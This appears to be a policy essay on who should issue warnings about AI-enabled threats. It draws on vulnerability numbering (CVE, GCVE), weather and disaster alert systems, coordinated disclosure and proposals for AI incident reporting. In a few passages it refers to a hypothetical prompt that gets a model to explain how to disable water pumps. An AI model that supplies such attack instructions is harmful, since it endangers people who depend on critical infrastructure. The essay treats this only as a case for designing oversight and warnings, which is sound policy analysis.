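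Europeans have built alternatives, including a vulnerability database run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. On 16 April 2025, the day the American contract was due to expire, founders at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre announced a more radical scheme called Global CVE (GCVE). Dulaunoy (2026), who works on the scheme, describes in *GCVE* how it operates without a central registry. Each participating organisation receives a number to use in its identifiers and chooses the rest itself, so two organisations can never issue the same identifier and nobody waits for approval. Zero is the number for the existing CVE list, so the Langflow flaw CVE-2026-55255 becomes GCVE-0-2026-55255. Organisations publish records on their own servers, and the scheme maintains a signed directory of where to find them. In January 2026 GCVE also opened a public database that gathers the records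 in one place (GCVE, 2026).

Under GCVE, readers decide which publishers to trust. Several organisations can report that attackers are exploiting a flaw and attach their evidence, whereas CISA publishes a single verdict in its catalogue. A national security team can use this variety, but a hospital's IT manager has no time to assess forty publishers. She would probably accept whichever ones her software supplier preselected, and the supplier would become her official source without any duty to her. Natalie Page of the security firm Talion welcomed the reduced reliance on one body but warned against confusing organisations or drifting out of line with the American list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Welcome Global Cybersecurity Vulnerability Enumeration Launch*.

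AI has meanwhile put a different strain on the original list. The programme published 48,171 records in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Starks's *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (2026) reports more than 67,000 for 2026 by mid-September, which works out to about 94,000 a year. CISA responded with a plan for a "Quality Era". Tom Alrich, who works on standard product names, replied that the plan ignored the programme's biggest problem, the growing share of records with no machine-readable name for the affected software. Without that name, a hospital's tools may not match a record to the hospital's machines, so staff may miss a published warning.

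CISA wants AI companies to join the CVE programme. OpenAI already numbers flaws in its own products, and Anthropic became a numbering authority on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan (2026) in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. A six-month pilot covers AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires a company to supply reproducible evidence and have a person check each finding. The company may not number a flaw if the product's maker is a numbering authority. Otherwise, it must tell the maker that the maker can choose an authority, and it may number and publish the flaw itself if no authority has done so after 72 hours. The company must also limit how long users are exposed to a publicly known flaw with no fix.

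Seventy-two hours is reasonable for a company with a security team, but a volunteer who maintains free software at weekends could easily miss the message. The requirement for a human check is sensible. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, found that only one of five flaws identified by Anthropic's Mythos was valid, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Five is a very small sample, but someone had to investigate each one. In August 2026 the programme's board also discussed duplicate findings and who should get credit for them (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2026). Companies running similar models over the same code will probably find many of the same flaws.

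The list works less well for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI (2025) says its numbering policy covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to stop a town's water pumps does not obviously do any of those things.

### A shared format with separate issuers

Weyrich and his colleagues wanted Swiss forecasters to keep issuing their own warnings but present them on a common scale. A common format for the whole message already exists. OASIS, an industry standards body, adopted the Common Alerting Protocol in 2004, and the UN's telecommunications agency endorsed it three years later. The protocol is a computer-readable form on which the sender must state whether the message is real or a test, whether it is a new alert, an update or a cancellation, and whether it is public or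 restricted. Other fields cover the affected area, when the warning expires and what people should do.

The protocol also makes the sender rate urgency, severity and certainty separately. Using these ratings, the NSA could have replaced its two seemingly contradictory encryption messages of 2 December 2026 with one stating that the possible harm was severe, that people had months to act, and how sure the agency was.

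In the United States, more than a thousand federal, state and local authorities use the protocol to send alerts to mobile phones and broadcasters through a gateway run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The gateway checks that the sender has permission to use it, but not that the alert is accurate. On 13 January 2018, during a drill, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent the public a real alert that said a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The agency cancelled the alert within minutes, which kept it from reaching more phones but did not inform people who had already read it. The correction came 38 minutes after the alert because nobody had prepared one. A shared channel for AI warnings would spread errors just as quickly, so its operator should require every issuer to have a correction ready.

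Since 2007, European weather services have published their warnings on a shared website, Meteoalarm, using the same scale of green, yellow, orange and red. Each service sets its own thresholds, because a snowfall that is routine in Norway could cause severe disruption in Portugal. A driver who crosses a border may therefore see an orange warning turn yellow without knowing whether the storm is weaker there or the threshold is higher.

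A common scale is also useful when experts disagree. Countries rate nuclear accidents on an international scale from one to seven, and each country normally rates its own accidents. In March 2011 Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at four. The French regulator rated it at six within days, and Japan raised its own rating to seven a month later. Both governments could publish their ratings, and the public could see how much they differed. Outsiders can't challenge an AI developer's rating as easily, because each company still uses its own scale.

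### Consensus before publication

Separate sources can also agree on a forecast before anyone publishes it. Since 1997, forecasters from southern Africa's national weather services have met before the rainy season at the Southern African Regional Climate Outlook Forum. They compare their models and agree on one map, which gives the probability that each zone's rainfall will be in the driest, middle or wettest third of past years. With no information, each third would get about 33%, so an outlook of 40%, 35% and 25% only slightly favours a dry season. Each service then adapts the map to its own country. Neighbours that share rivers and grain markets can plan from the same forecast.

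Many people misread the first outlook as a definite prediction of drought. A strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often brings drought to southern Africa, was developing in 1997, and the forum's forecasters agreed to raise the odds of a dry season across much of the region. In Zimbabwe some lenders cut credit and some farmers planted less, but the rains in much of the region turned out better than people had feared.

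Consensus can also make a forecast too cautious. Researchers later compared the African forums' outlooks with actual rainfall and found that the forums had given too much probability to the middle category, "near normal". That is the easiest forecast for officials to agree on and the least embarrassing if it proves wrong. A committee of AI developers and agencies would be similarly tempted to call a threat "moderate".

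Recording dissent is a partial remedy. The Bank of England sets one interest rate but publishes how each committee member voted. An AI warning committee could likewise announce a six-to-three vote against a warning and let the three dissenters explain why. The public would receive one decision and see how firmly the committee supported it.

The dissent has to reach the people who rely on the decision. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged, in a joint estimate, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau objected in writing that the evidence did not make a compelling case. Officials then published a summary that left out this objection, which turned out to be right. An AI agency that records its staff's disagreements only in a classified annex could mislead people in the same way.

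### An official lead with free private comment

The US Geological Survey is the federal agency responsible for warning about earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and landslides, but anyone else may publish their own view. Its volcano observatories use four alert levels, from "normal" to "warning", and a separate colour code for aviation. In Alaska, the Survey runs the observatory with the state university and the state's geologists, so many of the people best able to contradict an official warning help write it and can still publish their own views.

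This arrangement depends on the official body answering its rivals promptly. Iben Browning, a business consultant trained in zoology, announced a roughly even chance of a major earthquake on the New Madrid fault, in the central United States, around 3 December 1990. The Survey's scientists saw no merit in his method, which based the date on tidal forces, but the federal panel that evaluates earthquake predictions did not publish its detailed rejection until October, after months of news coverage. Schools closed and television crews drove to New Madrid, Missouri, but the predicted earthquake did not occur.

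A ban would have stopped Browning, but it would also have stopped a seismologist with good evidence. A deadline for the official reply would have done more good. When a prominent claim about AI frightens people, a rule could require the responsible agency to say within two days whether it agrees, disagrees or does not yet know. Even "we do not yet know" would have been better than the NSA's silence in the last week of November 2026.

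### Restricted notice first, public warning later

Security researchers usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately and the two agree on a publication date. If the finder can't reach the maker, or if the flaw affects many makers, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can step in. The Center normally publishes after 45 days even if no fix is ready, and Google's research team normally allows 90 days. These deadlines stop makers from using secrecy to avoid fixing the flaw.

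In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The flaw affected many companies' software. He told the companies in secret, and they released their fixes together on 8 July. Other researchers worked out the details about two weeks later, sooner than he had planned, but anyone who had already installed the update was protected.

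The disclosure of the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, which affected most modern processors, went less well. Google's researchers told Intel about them in June 2017, and the companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. Intel told selected customers, some of them Chinese, but not the US government's computer emergency team. Reporters pieced the story together on 2 and 3 January, and smaller cloud companies had to start responding just as attackers learned of the flaws. Coordinated disclosure lets a company decide who hears first, and it may choose its biggest customers over the people most at risk.

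American aviation law has a rule against this kind of selective warning. On 5 December 1988 an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Helsinki that someone would bomb a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States within two weeks. The US government passed the warning to airlines and embassies, and the embassy in Moscow posted it for its staff. On 21 December a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Investigators concluded that the call was a hoax and its timing a coincidence, but the victims' families wanted to know why diplomats had received a warning that passengers had not been given.

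In 1990 Congress barred officials from warning only selected travellers about a threat to civil aviation, unless the threat applied only to them. The State Department follows a similar "no double standard" principle for Americans abroad. If it warns its own staff of a danger that other Americans share, it should warn those Americans too. The drawback is that an official with a weak tip may have to choose between alarming everyone and telling nobody, including colleagues who could have checked it.

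Critics of the AI companies' restricted cybersecurity programmes make much the same objection as the Lockerbie families. Runtime's *Cybersecurity AI now lives in gated communities* argues that established security vendors can see future models that their challengers can't. *Policy Pulse* adds that private vetting lists exclude independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain much of the software that everyone else uses.

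The aviation rule can't carry over to software unchanged, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps every attacker who reads about it, whereas telling passengers about a bomb threat gives the bomber no new weapon. But the rule could apply to advice. If people change their own behaviour because of secret knowledge about a threat, the rule could require them to tell everyone else in the same danger to make the same change, without explaining how the attack works. Anthropic and OpenAI partly did this on 5 December 2026, when they announced that they would replace their own vulnerable encryption by mid-2027. They did not say which systems they would move first, and doing so might have revealed the affected algorithm.

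### What people have proposed for AI

Most proposals for AI warnings borrow from coordinated disclosure, and few go as far as warning the public.

In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a clearinghouse after interviewing 66 experts. "Finders", such as developers, evaluators and independent researchers, would report dangerous capabilities to a central coordinator, which would pass the serious reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. Having one coordinator would let a worried researcher know whom to call, but each field would keep its own response team, with CISA leading on cyberattacks, for example. The proposal does not forbid other channels. It aims to give defenders as much time as possible before the news gets out, and it sets no date for telling the public.

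The United States has since built parts of this without a central coordinator. In 2024 companies had to report certain test results to the Commerce Department under an order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, which O'Brien and colleagues had discussed as a possible non-governmental coordinator, agreed to share information about threats and worrying capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists six members, so university researchers and Chinese developers are not included. The clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409 handles software flaws, while the NSA separately assesses what models can do. Still, AI companies told the NSA and CAISI about their cryptography findings in the summer of 2026, which suggests that reporting from finders to government can work without a new law, though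 the later steps, from government to hospitals, went worse.

Ortega borrows from nuclear power, aviation and biological research, where operators must report near misses. In 2024 an American nuclear plant had to report that a backup containment system had not worked for eight hours, although there was no threat of a meltdown. Under his proposal, the agency would first help to contain an incident, then investigate its cause with access to the developer's records, and could then order every relevant developer to change its safeguards. Ortega admits that a developer could report less by making fewer claims in its national security case, and suggests that the agency might review the cases in advance. His first stage is a restricted notice, but it has legal force and no public stage follows it.

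Under the Federation of American Scientists memo, an enlarged CAISI could issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings". These would go through the emergency channels of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions, rather than to the public. CAISI's director could also put assessments into the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of the Council's senior committees. The weekly council that the former CISA chief proposed in 2026 would have a similarly small audience.

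*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) focuses on how the government would learn of a danger. It proposes a hotline staffed by people who understand AI emergencies, inspectors stationed inside AI companies as they are in American nuclear plants, and regular drills. The METR staff who have desks at Anthropic are close to such inspectors, except that Anthropic invited them and can remove them.

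| Proposal | Closest existing arrangement | Who would receive the warning |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' clearinghouse (2024) | Coordinated disclosure with a coordinator | Agencies, developers and other defenders |
| Ortega's incident regime (2025) | Restricted notice, with the powers of a safety regulator | One agency, then whoever must help contain the harm |
| Enlarged CAISI (2025) | Restricted notice with no public stage | The president and the National Security Council |
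| Stanford researchers' coordination centre for AI flaws (2025) | One hub for many finders, as with the CVE list | Developers and others whom a flaw affects |
| Former CISA chief's weekly council (2026) | Consensus before a restricted notice | One senior White House official |
| Hersman's centre for AI threats (2026) | Restricted notice, with less secret versions for wider sharing | Cleared officials and companies, then some others |

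None of these proposals would give anyone an exclusive right to warn, and none resembles a weather service, which has to tell the public.

### One finding, two designs

The table compares how the clearinghouse and Ortega's regime would handle the university team's discovery about the water pumps, assuming everyone does their job. The 24-hour deadline and the investigation after 20 days come from Ortega, and the other timings are invented.

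| Day | Clearinghouse | Incident regime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team tells the developer and the coordinator. | The team tells the developer. |
| 2 | The coordinator passes the report to CISA and asks other developers to test their models. | The message waits in the developer's inbox. |
| 4 | CISA repeats the test on simulated pumps. The developer starts blocking such requests. | The developer's staff read the message and decide that it weakens a claim in their national security case. |
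| 5 | CISA and the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees water utilities, draft advice. | The 24 hours run out, and the developer telephones the agency. |
| 7 | Water utilities learn how to protect their pumps. | The agency warns water utilities, and the developer blocks the requests. |
| 25 | The working group considers longer-term repairs. | The agency starts to investigate, using the developer's logs to see whether anyone else has tried this. |
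| Later | Developers share what they have learned. | The agency orders every relevant developer to test for the problem. |

In the clearinghouse, the report could stall before anyone sends it. Testing the model's instructions on a real water system might be a crime, so a team without a lawyer may decide not to report. The coordinator may also have more reports than its staff can handle, as the CVE programme's experience suggests. If the developer says the instructions would not work, nobody is responsible for settling the dispute, a gap that O'Brien and colleagues noticed in the existing arrangements. CISA could repeat the test, but only if it had the staff and access to the model.

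Ortega's regime depends more on the developer. The 24 hours start only when the company discovers an incident, so an unread email does not start them. The company also decides whether the finding weakens its case. If the case claimed that the model could not help a novice attack critical infrastructure, the finding clearly weakens it. If it claimed only that the model's safeguards were "reasonable", the company's lawyers could argue that the finding does not. The team could telephone the agency itself, but Ortega leaves open how reports from outsiders would work. He also leaves open what happens with a model that anyone can download, where the developer may have no logs and no way to block anything.

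The incident regime is better at finding out whether the danger has already led to harm, because its agency can demand records. The clearinghouse is better at warning other developers, who may have the same problem. A government could adopt both by having the outside team report to a coordinator that can demand the developer's logs.

In either design, water utilities get the warning before the public does. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many of them small and without security staff, so a notice to all of them would reach tens of thousands of people. Someone would probably forward it to a journalist on the first day. The agency would need to write its public warning before sending the restricted one, or its first public statement would probably be a reply to a leak.
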